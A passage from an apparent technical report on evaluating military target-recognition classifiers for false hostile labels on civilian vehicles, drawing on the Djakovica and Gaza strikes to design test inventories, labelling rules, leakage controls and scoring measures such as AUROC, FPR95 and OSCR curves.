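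According to the committee's reconstruction, a pilot saw three dark green vehicles of the same shape near a burning house at about 10:30 and took them for troop carriers. An F-16 bombed the first at about 11:10. Other aircraft joined the attack, and at 12:16 one crew verified a large convoy on a main road as Yugoslav army and then bombed it. Doubts arose at about 12:40 because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size, and at about 13:00 an order suspended the attacks until crews could verify the target.

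NATO said the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the naked eye from 15,000 feet, or about 5 km. It cited their movement, size, shape, colour, spacing and speed, and reports that Serb forces were using civilian vehicles. The committee concluded that the crews had not deliberately attacked civilians and recommended against an investigation, though it thought they could have benefited from looking from a lower altitude early on. The account of what the pilots saw is NATO's own, because the committee relied almost entirely on public documents and NATO had answered the Prosecutor's questions about specific incidents only in general terms.

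Unlike size, shape and colour, spacing is a property of a convoy, so a test made of single tractors in empty fields would leave it out. This may not matter for a classifier that examines one vehicle at a time, but it could for a system that also follows groups of vehicles. The cockpit video is also relevant because two views of the same vehicles suggested different answers, and the view from the aircraft's own sensor was apparently the better one.

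The second strike, on 29 December 2008, hit a flatbed truck and its load outside a metal workshop near Jabalya, in the northern Gaza Strip. The Israeli military announced that day that it had hit a Hamas vehicle carrying dozens of Grad-type rockets, and it published video of the attack, a missile strike by a drone. Two days later the workshop's owner gave a different account by telephone to the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem (Samur, 2008, *Eight young men killed when army bombs truck of metal workshop*). He said that relatives and neighbours were rescuing his equipment after a bomb had destroyed the house next door, and that they had taken tools, welding rods and cooking-gas canisters and were loading the oxygen cylinders he used at work. He said the missile killed his son and seven others. *Precisely Wrong* (Human Rights Watch, 2009) gives a count of nine dead, which includes a man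 who died of his wounds on 2 January.

Human Rights Watch measured cylinders that the family had moved from the workshop earlier that day. They were 1.62 metres long and 20 centimetres across. A Grad rocket is 2.87 metres long. In the video, men load the cylinders crossways onto the truck, and a Grad would have been longer than the truck was wide. The truck was in view for more than two minutes before the missile struck.

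In April 2009 the Israeli military acknowledged that the truck had been carrying oxygen tanks, which it described as "similar in appearance to Grad Missiles". It said intelligence had convincingly indicated a shipment of rockets from a known Hamas factory to a launch site. It also said four of the dead were Hamas operatives. Relatives denied this, and Human Rights Watch found none of the victims' names on a Hamas list of its dead fighters, though the list may have been incomplete.

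Length was the best clue in the images, but a classifier may not have access to it. At 10 centimetres per pixel, the cylinder would be about 16 pixels long and the rocket 29. That difference remains if the software adjusts each cropped image for the object's distance from the camera, but not if it stretches every object to fill the same frame. The classifier would then have only proportions and detail to tell the objects apart. Evaluators should therefore crop and resize test images the same way the system does in the field, using correct distance data.

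The intelligence report also led the Israeli forces to expect rockets. Operators can similarly assign some recognisers a target type for the day's mission. If that setting changes what the classifier accepts, a test run without it would not measure how the classifier behaves on such a mission.

A peacetime inventory would probably have included the tractors near Djakovica and the truck and gas cylinders in Gaza, but it would not have included a column of refugees or a crowd emptying a damaged workshop, because people do these things in wartime. Evaluators can add such scenes as arrangements of objects already on the list.

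Weaker reports can be useful too. In *Bombing Myopia*, a post on a Lebanese blog, Hamoui (2006) wrote of seeing television footage of two water-drilling trucks burning in Beirut after Israel had described them as full of weapons. Human Rights Watch suggested that a garbage truck beside a house in Lebanon may have contributed to an Israeli strike on the house, since Hezbollah often fired missiles from trucks. The blog post is thin evidence and the garbage truck's role is conjecture, so neither would support a finding against anyone. Choosing a test object requires much less evidence, because if the report is wrong, the evaluator has only taken some unnecessary pictures.

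### Deciding which trucks count as civilian

Drilling rigs pose a problem that combine harvesters mostly don't, because the same model of truck can carry a drill, a crane or a rocket launcher, and an owner can swap one for another. The target recognition literature calls commercial vehicles fitted with weapons "technicals", and *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists them among possible targets. The chapter leaves open whether detecting the civilian version of a military truck counts as a correct detection or a false alarm.

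It suggests putting doubtful objects in a "don't care" class, whose members don't affect the score. Careless use of this class can hide the errors the test is meant to find. Suppose a test has 300 images of trucks with mounted equipment, and the classifier labels 60 of them hostile, a rate of 20%. If evaluators then decide that 50 of those 60 images show "don't care" objects, the rate drops to 10 out of 250, or 4%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

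The Israeli military made a similar move after it accepted that the truck had held oxygen. It argued that Hamas would probably have used the cylinders to make rockets. Human Rights Watch replied that a possible future use does not make an object a military objective under the laws of war, and that such objects are presumed civilian. In a test, evaluators can prevent this kind of argument by writing the labelling rule before they see any results. A workable rule could read as follows:

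- The label describes the vehicle as it was when the camera recorded it. A truck with a drill in May is civilian, and the same truck with a launcher in June is not.
- Labellers use records from the ground, such as the owner's name, the day's work and close-up photographs. They don't use the test image, since they might be fooled by the same features as the classifier.
- A vehicle with a weapon, a weapon mount or a military load stays out of the civilian set.
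- A civilian tool on a truck is civilian, whatever the truck's colour or original buyer, if its owner was using it for civilian work.
- If the records can't settle the matter, the object is "don't care". The evaluators publish how many objects this affects, and the result with and without them.

A surplus army truck that a farmer uses to move hay counts as civilian under this rule. If the army's version is on the target list, no classifier could tell the two apart from an image of the truck alone. Evaluators should report such vehicles separately, because a hostile label on one of them points to a problem with the target list rather than the classifier.

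Two people outside the developer's team could apply the rule to each object independently, one who knows farm and building machinery and one who knows military vehicles. A third person, with legal advice, would settle disagreements. They should label the objects during data collection, as *Definitions and Performance Measures* recommends, instead of months afterwards. The paper also warns that the resulting "truth" is really expert opinion. Labels are least reliable for vehicles that happened to drive through the scene, because nobody recorded what they were.

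### A plan for an invented farming district

Suppose an army wants to use the five-class recogniser from the first section on a drone over a flat farming district from June to September. The drone's infrared camera looks down at an angle from 500 or 1,000 metres. The evaluators compile an inventory of 300 object types from registers, statistics, business records and aerial images. They randomly draw two in every fifteen types from each group, 40 in total, and then add 20 hard cases from the remaining types.

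| Group | Types in inventory | Sampled types | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractors, trailers and towed implements | 90 | 12 | 3 |
| Harvesters and sprayers | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Cars, vans and trucks, empty or loaded | 105 | 14 | 4 |
| Trucks with mounted equipment | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| Tanks, pipes, generators and stacked goods | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Sheds, greenhouses and shelters | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 300 | 40 | 20 |

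Trucks with mounted equipment make up only 5% of the inventory, so the draw yields two of them. They are also the most likely to be mistaken for a rocket launcher or a howitzer, so the evaluators add a drilling rig, two concrete pumps, two crane trucks and a truck with a lifting platform. The four loaded trucks carry drainage pipes, oxygen cylinders, timber poles and a long load under a tarpaulin. The remaining hard cases include a tracked tractor, a combine harvester, a self-propelled sprayer, a generator on a trailer, a tarpaulin shelter and a plastic-covered greenhouse.

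For each type, the evaluators find two separate examples, so that one machine's missing panel or odd paint doesn't decide the result. They photograph each example from four directions (front, rear, side and a front corner), at both heights and in three conditions:

1. at midday, with the engine running;
2. an hour after sunset, soon after work has stopped;
3. before dawn, after a night of cooling.

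Buildings and other objects without engines are imaged at the same three times of day. Each type has 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 48 images, which makes 2,880 for the 60 types. Of these, 1,920 show sampled types and 960 show hard cases.

The front and rear views are worth the expense because vehicles are harder to recognise from the ends. In the simulated radar test, people did worse when the missile launcher faced directly towards or away from the sensor. See and colleagues also cite a study of model ships in which people could tell a merchant ship from a warship 80% of the time from the side at a simulated distance of 26 km, but only about 10% of the time when the ship was nearly bow-on.

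The evaluators then add 100 images of scenes based on the two strikes. Half show a column of evenly spaced tractors with trailers, and half show people loading gas cylinders onto a flatbed truck. These images repeat types already in the test, so the evaluators score them separately and leave them out of the district's rate.

Using two-thirds sampled objects and one-third hard ones is a judgement, and a developer who already had a good random sample from the same district could reasonably reverse the proportions. Whether 40 sampled types are enough depends on the claim the army wants to make. The 48 images of one harvester can't replace images of 48 different harvesters.

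*Definitions and Performance Measures* recommends that a test plan also list the features it will not test. Here the list would include winter, rain, dust, damaged vehicles and cold machines at midday. The three test conditions tie engine heat to time of day, so the test can't separate their effects. Adding cold machines at midday as a fourth condition would bring the total to 64 images per type, or 3,840 for the 60 types.

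## Keeping the test objects unfamiliar and the comparison fair

The plan for the farming district determines which objects the evaluators photograph, but whether those objects are new to the classifier depends on how the developer built it. A crane truck that is missing from the target list may still have been in the training images. The classifier may also reject the truck because of something unrelated to it, such as the camera used.

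### Objects that were already in training

Developers often divide a set of images at random, train on most of them and test on the rest. With vehicles, this puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. A sensor that circles a harvester takes a picture every few degrees, and the view from 42° is almost the same as the view from 40°. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) avoided new random splits of radar images for this reason.

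Near-copies of test photographs in the training data can raise a network's accuracy considerably. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that a network trained on pictures and captions was about 14 points more accurate on test photographs with nearly identical copies in its training data than on those without. Some of that gap may arise because widely copied pictures are also easier to recognise.

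If a test object appeared in training, it skews the hostile-label rate in a direction that depends on how the developer used it. If the developer used the harvester as a counterexample, the rate will be too low because the classifier has learned to reject it, whereas an object from a known class will make the rate too high because the classifier will accept it.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes the second mistake in a test on scanned documents, which used memos as the unfamiliar class although the network had trained on them. The rejection method's AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing, because it correctly treated memos as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos, AUROC for the same class was 0.911. An evaluator could make the same mistake by testing with a bulldozer, which seems an obvious choice of civilian object but is one of the ten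 vehicle classes in MSTAR, a public set of radar images that many recognisers train on.

Balachandran also proposes a check that needs no retraining. A simple classifier with labels can usually separate a leaked class from the others easily, but no rejection method without labels can pick it out. The check flagged 18 of 20 deliberately leaked cases and one of 32 clean ones. The 52 cases came from four networks, so they are not independent. The check would also miss a leaked counterexample, since the classifier rejects those easily.

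The dependable way to keep test objects unfamiliar is to split the images by object type, so that all images of one harvester model go either to training or to the test. To do this, evaluators need the developer's full list of training objects, including the counterexamples. They should also search the training images for near-copies of the test images.

Evaluators can also make the reverse mistake and count an image as unfamiliar when it contains a known object. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several sets that researchers use as unknowns for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the two worst sets, 59.5% and 57% of the images showed an object from a known class, and a classifier that correctly recognised the object was marked wrong. In one of these sets, more than 85% of a strong method's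 apparent errors came from images of this kind.

Some of the results described earlier come from test sets that contained known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 27% of the images from the 360 classes that Bendale and Boult used to test OpenMax, and in 42% and 53% of the images in two sets that Vaze and colleagues built for their tests with 1,000 known classes. The classifiers in those tests were probably better at rejecting unfamiliar objects than their scores suggest.

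Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that only manual checking gives a clean and difficult test set, so they inspected every image in their replacement set, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The farming plan has 2,880 images, few enough to check the same way. The checker would look for any listed military vehicle in the frame, including one parked behind a barn.

### What a pretrained network has already seen

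Developers usually build a classifier from a backbone, a network that has already learned general features from a very large set of images, and then teach it the target classes. The backbone is often trained on ImageNet, whose classes include tractors, harvesters and army tanks. The classifier may therefore have been trained on tractors even if the developer never labelled one.

Researchers met this problem in zero-shot learning, where a network must name classes it has had no example images of. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) found that seven of the 12 supposedly unseen classes in one standard test, and six of the ten in another, were among the 1,000 ImageNet classes used for pretraining. Researchers fixed this by choosing new test classes outside those 1,000.

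Testers can confirm that an object is unfamiliar only if they have a list of what the backbone was trained on. Many recent backbones were trained on images from across the web, and *OODBench* (2026) argues that category-based definitions of "unseen" fail for such models. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) adds that outsiders often cannot inspect the pretraining data.

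It is less clear that this exposure changes the results much. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) compares two versions of the same network, one pretrained on all of ImageNet and the other on ImageNet without the classes that would later count as unseen. Their accuracy on the unseen classes was 56.4% and 55.8%. The second network also had fewer images to learn from, which may explain even this small difference. However, the task was to group new kinds of office object, not to reject them.

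Bitterwolf and colleagues studied how well models reject objects from unknown classes. Pretraining on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes generally helped, but it did not help noticeably more when the unknown classes were in that larger set. This suggests that the benefit comes from better general features rather than from having seen the particular object.

Training on photographs may also help little with other kinds of image. *ICONIC-444* (2026) used specialised industrial pictures of almonds to test three rejection methods built on CLIP, a network trained on web images and their captions. These methods generally did worse than methods designed for the task. A backbone trained on thousands of tractor photographs may likewise help little with a tractor in infrared, though the almond test did not examine that.

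*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm* proposes defining "out of distribution" separately for each stage of training. A target recognition test report that followed this proposal might state: "No images of this type of crane truck were among the labelled targets or the counterexamples. The backbone's pretraining data probably included photographs of crane trucks, but the evaluators could not inspect that data."

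If the fielded recogniser uses the same backbone, the backbone's exposure to tractors in pretraining is part of how the system works and doesn't invalidate the test. But it limits what a good result on tractors shows about objects that seldom appear online, such as a trailer welded together by a local mechanic. Evaluators can report results separately for objects that are common online and those that are rare there. If the developer controls the pretraining, evaluators can also repeat the test with a backbone trained without the relevant classes.

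### Choosing the threshold on other objects

Suppose the evaluators run the 60 object types through the classifier, then choose the threshold that leaves only three types with a hostile label. The hostile-label rate is then 5%, but only because they picked the threshold to produce that figure. A developer can unintentionally make a milder version of the same error by trying several thresholds and rejection methods on the test objects and reporting the best result.

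Researchers sometimes openly use test data to set thresholds. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* did this for competing methods to give them their best chance against the new one, and acknowledged that it was unrealistic. That is a fair advantage to give them in a comparison, but an army could not set a threshold this way in the field. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) includes such thresholds only as a theoretical reference and describes them as "not deployable".

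The usual remedy is to set aside other unfamiliar objects for tuning. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) requires the tuning and test sets to share no classes, so that new pictures of the same class don't count as new objects. To measure how much this matters, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted rejection methods on half of the images from one unfamiliar dataset and scored them on the other half. They then fitted the same methods on different unfamiliar datasets and scored them on the same test images.

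The result depended on how much the method could learn from the unfamiliar images. Scores were not inflated when developers chose a single number on a designated tuning dataset, as is common. When they chose it on the test dataset itself, AUROC was too high by about 0.005 with ImageNet and 0.015 with CIFAR-100.

A method that fitted a weight to every feature did far worse. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, its AUROC was 0.945 when it had seen other images from the test dataset and 0.747 when it had not. A score with nothing to tune reached 0.808. The fitted method had mostly learned to recognise the test dataset, so testing it on held-out images from that dataset did not expose the problem.

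It therefore seems reasonable to set a target recogniser's threshold using a modest group of confusers, as long as the test contains none of the same types. If the developer trains a whole rejection stage on confusers, evaluators should also exclude from the test the collections those training images came from.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that tuning the same methods on different sets of objects could change their ranking. They propose tuning with only the known classes. The developer trains several copies of the network, each without a few randomly chosen classes, and picks the settings that best reject the missing classes on average. This worked better than tuning on random noise or slightly altered training images for methods with many settings, and about as well for those with few.

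Leaving target classes out of training would keep every civilian confuser free for the test. It suits a five-class recogniser poorly, though, because removing even one class changes the network considerably. The omitted classes would also be military vehicles, which may resemble the remaining targets in different ways from farm machinery.

### Replacing objects that failed

If the classifier labels a combine harvester a tank, the developer will naturally add harvester images marked "not a target" and retrain it. This is worth doing and probably fixes the error for that harvester. But the harvester is now an in-library confuser, so repeating the test with it no longer measures how the system treats unfamiliar objects. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard set of tests for rejection methods, corrected this fault from its earlier version, in which some categories appeared in both the training counterexamples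 and the test. That overlap had turned the test into ordinary classification.

Adding an "anything else" class may not work for objects unlike the ones in that class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" made up of cups and skyscrapers. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

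The evaluators need a fresh sample of object types to repeat the test. Once the developer has seen results for individual types, the evaluators should retire the whole old sample, not just the types that failed. Suppose nine of the 60 types fail, and the developer trains on those nine. The other 51 all passed the first time, so even an unchanged classifier would now make close to zero errors on them.

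The evaluators can prepare for this when they first draw from the inventory. In the farming plan, they could use the random order to draw three samples of 40 types each, keep the second and third secret from the developer, and then choose the hard cases from the remaining 180 types. Trucks with mounted equipment are in the shortest supply. The three samples would use six of the 15 types and the first set of hard cases six more, leaving three for later rounds. After those, the evaluators would have to look for trucks in other districts. They can keep testing the failed types to check that old errors have not returned, but should report those results as in-library.

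### Military and civilian images from different collections

Tanks and tractors are rarely photographed in the same place. The tank images may come from a dry test range in spring and the tractor images from a green valley in August, taken with a different camera. The soil, image sharpness and viewing angle then differ between the two sets as consistently as the vehicles do.

If the developer also uses farm images as counterexamples, the classifier can learn to reject anything that looks like the farm collection. It will then reject every new tractor from that collection and score very well on the test. On a drone, the same camera films tanks and tractors in the same fields, so the difference between image collections disappears.

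Taking the unfamiliar images from a different collection can make rejection look easier, even without counterexamples. In *BackMix*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 12 classes of everyday object. AUROC was 0.67 when the unfamiliar images came from six other classes in the same collection, and 0.75 when they came from a separate collection of nature photographs. Part of that gap arises because plants and animals look less like the known classes than the six other classes do.

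Wang and colleagues then tested the role of the background directly. When they placed the known objects on random backgrounds, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.59. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored 0.84 on the same test. On ordinary images, its AUROC was 0.70, slightly higher than the first network's, but its accuracy on known classes was lower, at 76% compared with 80%.

### How much radar classifiers learn from the background

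Shaya's preprint tests this dependence in radar images of vehicles from MSTAR and a newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, which covers 40 models of civilian cars, buses, trucks and special vehicles in five kinds of scene. For each type of input, Shaya took a network pretrained on photographs, trained it on the radar images in three separate runs, and averaged the results. For the "background only" input, a square of zeros covered the vehicle in both training and test images. For "vehicle only", zeros covered everything outside a square around the vehicle.

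| Test | Full image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 10 classes | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 classes, scenes also in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 classes, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR test, a square covered everything except a frame 16 pixels wide. The square was the same size for every vehicle, so the network could not use it to infer the vehicle's size. In ATRNet-STAR, the vehicles are not always centred, so the square's position might still have helped identify them. Shaya therefore trained another network on the position alone, and it reached only 5.2%.

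The 73.3% shows that the background contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles. It does not mean that the background accounts for three-quarters of a normal classifier's accuracy, because the vehicle alone gives 98.5%. The test on new scenes is better evidence that a network trained on full images relies on the background, since removing it there raised accuracy by eight points.

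Near-copies may also account for part of the 63.3%. Shaya kept the official ATRNet-STAR split, which is random, so views of the same patch of ground from neighbouring angles can appear in both the training and test sets.

Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the experiment with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle covered, its accuracy was 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points above the first network's. On full images, the two networks scored almost the same, so the difference would not have shown up in the usual accuracy figure.

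In a second experiment, Shaya trained networks on images taken with the radar looking down at two angles, then tested them at one of those angles. Thirty of the 40 vehicle classes had training images at both angles. The other ten had them only at the angle not used in the test. Shaya ran four rounds with a different group of ten each time, so every class lacked training images at the test angle once.

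| Gap between the two angles | Accuracy when no class had images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing classes when the other 30 had them | Missing-class images labelled as one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

At a gap of 45°, the network assigned 89.5% of the missing-class images to a class that was in the library at that angle. Random guessing among all 40 classes would have put 75% there. The share is below 75% at the smaller gaps because the network still named many of the missing vehicles correctly. Counting only its mistakes, 84%, 96% and 98% went to library classes as the gap widened, compared with the 77% expected from random errors. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to treat the look of the test angle as a sign that the vehicle was from a class it had seen there.

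This experiment bears on unfamiliar objects only by analogy. Each missing class was absent from training at only one angle, and the network had 230 training images of it at the other. All 40 classes were civilian, so none of the errors was a hostile label. Shaya describes the errors as confident identifications, but only labels were counted, and no confidence scores were reported. The network also had no way to reject an image. Still, if all of a target recogniser's training images of tanks came from one angle or one site, it could make the same kind of association and favour "tank" for a tractor seen under those conditions.

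Moving between collections can also make a classifier give nearly everything the same label. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained classifiers on ship images from one radar satellite and tested them on much sharper images from another. One classifier had an overall accuracy of 64.5%, but it labeled almost every cargo ship correctly and no tankers or fishing boats, so its average accuracy across the three classes was 33.3%, no better than guessing. If civilian test images come from a different sensor, a classifier might similarly reject all of them or label them all as tanks, whatever they show.

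### Controls for differences between collections

The best control is a matched collection, in which the same sensor images military and civilian objects on the same ground and the same days, and the same software processes the images. Moving a few vehicles between sites is cheaper. The army could bring two of its trucks to the farming district, and the evaluators could take a tractor and a harvester to the test range. If the classifier labels the harvester hostile in 2% of the farm images and 40% of the range images, the low rate at the farm depended heavily on the setting.

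When evaluators can't move any vehicles, they can use a background-only control to check whether the two collections differ. They cover the object in every image and train a new network to tell the military images from the civilian ones. If the backgrounds don't differ and there are equal numbers of each, the network should be right about half the time. If it is right 90% of the time, the classifier under test could have relied on the same differences, and its low hostile-label rate is weak evidence about how it handles tractors themselves. The covered area needs a generous margin, since a vehicle's radar shadow or the ground warmed by its exhaust can also help identify it.

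An object-only control removes the background instead. If a recogniser trained on object-only images gives tractors a hostile label far more often than the original did, the background was probably helping the original reject them. The masking should be the same in training and testing, because a blank background is unfamiliar to a recogniser that never trained on one. Shaya cites an earlier MSTAR study in which removing the background only at test time cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. Shaya's own networks, which had trained on vehicle-only images, reached 98.5%. If vehicles are off-centre, evaluators should also run the control that uses only the position of the mask.

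Another option is to hold out one of the military classes, train on the rest and treat the missing class as unfamiliar. All the images then come from one collection, so the network can't use differences between collections to separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. Awais and colleagues did this with ships. With tankers held out, the best AUROC was 0.88 in one collection and 0.58 in the other. Both figures are optimistic because each is the best of six networks' results on that test.

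A held-out class can also be too similar to the remaining ones to give a reliable test. *Testing the Test* (2026) offers a check for this that needs no training. It finds each image's nearest neighbours by their features and counts how many belong to a different class. A high average means the classes overlap, and the score can then change direction depending on which class the evaluators hold out. Balachandran tried the check on the 52 cases with and without a leak, and it separated them no better than chance, so it does not replace a search for leaked training objects.

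## Scoring the test

The classifier outputs a label and a score for every test image. Evaluators usually begin by putting the labels in a confusion matrix, a table of how often a system mistakes each class of target for each of the others (He, Fu and Fu, 2023, *Review of Automatic Target Recognition Evaluation Method Development*). In an open-set test, the table also needs a row for every unfamiliar object type and a column for rejections. It soon becomes too large to read at a glance, so researchers summarise it with a few standard measures. They designed most of these to compare rejection methods, not to count hostile labels on civilian objects.

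### The hostile-label rate

The hostile-label rate at a threshold θ is

H(θ) = (unfamiliar civilian images with a hostile label and a score of at least θ) / (all unfamiliar civilian images)

If a classifier labels six of 100 images of unfamiliar civilian vehicles as hostile, its false-alarm rate is 6%. The test should use the same threshold for a hostile label that the army will use in the field, and that threshold has to be set before the test, using other objects.

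Unlike the usual open-set measures, this rate depends on which label the object gets, which matters when a recogniser also knows some civilian classes. Suppose a developer adds pickup trucks and tractors to the five military classes, and evaluators show the system 100 images of vans, crane trucks and other unfamiliar vehicles. It accepts 30 of them as known, labelling 24 as pickups or tractors and six as military vehicles. A competing system accepts only ten, but labels all ten as military vehicles. The competing system is worse, with ten relevant errors to the first system's six, because a van labelled as a pickup is in no more danger than one the system rejects. Under the usual measures it would score better, with ten errors to 30. If every known class is military, the two ways of counting give the same result.

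A system that rejects every object has a hostile-label rate of zero, so evaluators also have to report the share of real targets it identifies correctly at the same threshold.

The rate also doesn't give the share of hostile labels that are wrong, which depends on how common targets are in the scene. Kerns (2007) noted in a US Air Force master's thesis, *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, that the usual performance curves give the probability of a label given the true class, but a user who sees a label needs the probability of each true class.

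### AUROC and FPR95

He and colleagues call the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, the most common measure for recognisers that separate targets from non-targets. The full formula, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives it, adds half credit for ties:

AUROC = P(S_known > S_unfamiliar) + ½ P(S_known = S_unfamiliar)

Suppose three tanks score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 and two tractors score 0.80 and 0.30. The tank scores higher in five of the six tank-tractor pairs, all except 0.60 against 0.80, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

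AUROC requires no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods whose scores are on different scales. But a system in the field has one threshold, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee good results at that threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) makes this criticism after testing detectors of unusual inputs to AI systems trained by trial and error. Several methods, including the Mahalanobis distance on which Lee and colleagues' score is based, performed poorly at a single threshold even though their AUROC was useful for some kinds of anomaly. The paper recommends that developers choose a method according to what they need most, such as a good ranking, a controlled false-alarm rate or a fast warning.

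AUROC also does not measure whether the classifier names known objects correctly, as *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out. A classifier that scored every tank above every tractor but called every tank a howitzer would have an AUROC of 1.

FPR95 does use a threshold. Evaluators set it so that 95% of known objects pass, then report the share of unfamiliar objects that pass too:

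FPR95 = P(S_unfamiliar ≥ θ₉₅)

Here θ₉₅ is the score that 95% of known objects reach. A score that can't separate known objects from unfamiliar ones gives an FPR95 of about 0.95, because about 95% of the unfamiliar objects reach the threshold too. Some researchers instead set the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar objects, and use the same name for the share of known objects wrongly rejected. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* uses the first definition and *OOD-RL-Bench* the second. For a target recogniser, the first gives the share of tractors accepted as targets and the second gives the share of tanks missed, so a reader has to check which one a paper means.

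Even under the first definition, the 95% is a convention. An army might accept missing 20% of targets in order to mistake fewer tractors for targets, and FPR95 doesn't describe the system at that setting.

### Two classifiers with the same AUROC

In this hypothetical example, recognisers X and Y are each trained to recognise five classes, all military. To keep the arithmetic short, each gives only three different scores. Evaluators test both on 400 images of real targets and 400 images of unfamiliar civilian objects.

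| Score | Real targets, X and Y | Civilian objects, X | Civilian objects, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 320 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 80 | 20 | 260 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 320 | 120 |

The AUROC is the same for both:

X: 0.8 × (0.85 + 0.075) + 0.2 × (0.80 + 0.025) = 0.905

Y: 0.8 × (0.95 + 0.025) + 0.2 × (0.30 + 0.325) = 0.905

In each line, 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of real targets that get the higher and lower scores. Each bracket gives the share of civilian objects that score below those targets, plus half the share that tie with them.

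With the threshold at 0.90, both systems accept 80% of the targets. X labels 60 of the 400 civilian images hostile (15%), and Y labels 20 hostile (5%). The ranking reverses on FPR95. To accept 95% of the targets, the threshold must drop to 0.70, where X accepts 80 civilian images (20%) and Y accepts 280 (70%).

An army that will use a threshold of 0.90 should choose Y, but has to make sure nobody lowers the threshold later. An army that can't accept missing a fifth of the targets should choose X. AUROC doesn't distinguish between these cases because it averages over thresholds.

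Published results contain milder versions of this disagreement. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) tested rejection scores on a large network trained on 1,000 classes of photograph, using as unknowns the set of images that Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked by hand. The highest softmax probability had a better AUROC than the highest logit (0.83 against 0.79), but at the FPR95 threshold it accepted more of the unknown images (65% against 62%).

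Rabinowitz and colleagues also proposed F@C95, a measure that takes correct naming into account. It is the false positive rate at the threshold where the system still correctly names 95% of the known images it would name correctly with no threshold. The softmax and logit scores tied on this measure at 0.51. Their method, GHOST, lowers an image's score when its features are unusual for its predicted class. It did better than both on all three measures, with an F@C95 of 0.35.

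### The open-set classification rate curve

Dhamija and colleagues proposed the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve in 2018 because they wanted to score naming and rejection together without mixing the known and unknown images into one figure. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, made of two rates:

CCR(θ) = (known images that the classifier names correctly with a score of at least θ) / (all known images)

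FPR(θ) = (unfamiliar images with a score of at least θ for any known class) / (all unfamiliar images)

CCR is the correct classification rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Both rise as the threshold falls, and at the lowest threshold CCR equals the closed-set accuracy. CCR is measured only on known images and FPR only on unfamiliar ones, so adding more tractors to the test doesn't change the balance between them, though it did change pooled accuracy.

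The low end of the FPR axis usually matters most. Dhamija and colleagues' ordinary digit network named 90% of the digits when it accepted 10% of the Devanagari characters, but only 8% when it accepted 1% of them, and none at 0.1%. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) explains that researchers draw the FPR axis on a logarithmic scale because most applications need very few false positives. Some curves stop before they reach that region because the classifier gives many unfamiliar images a probability that the computer can't distinguish from 1, so no threshold will reject them without rejecting everything else.

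Curves can also cross. Another of Dhamija and colleagues' experiments used ten kinds of small photograph as the known classes and house numbers as the unknowns. The table gives the share of known images that each network named correctly at four false positive rates.

| Share of house numbers accepted | Network with a background class | Objectosphere network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
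| 0.1% | 30.2% | 33.9% |
| 1% | 48.0% | 50.7% |
| 10% | 69.8% | 68.9% |

Which network is better depends on how many mistakes the user will tolerate. With the curve, a reader can compare models at whatever setting they intend to use, which *OpenAUC* (2022) cites as an advantage over AUROC.

Many papers still reduce the curve to the area under it. Rabinowitz and colleagues object that this area, like AUROC, combines every threshold, although a system in use has only one, and they ask researchers to publish the curves as well. They report the area themselves, however, as did Bahavan and colleagues in 2026. Dhamija and colleagues had illustrated the danger with entries to a competition on predicting clicks on advertisements. They drew a precision-recall curve for each entry, and at almost every level of recall, some other entry had higher precision than the one with the largest area.

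If all of a recogniser's known classes are military, its FPR at the army's threshold equals the hostile-label rate, so evaluators can read that rate from the curve. If some known classes are civilian, evaluators should redraw the curve with the hostile-label rate on the horizontal axis, so that a van labelled as a civilian pickup no longer counts against the system.

### Openness

Some papers also give a figure called openness, which describes the test and not the classifier:

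openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (target classes + test classes))

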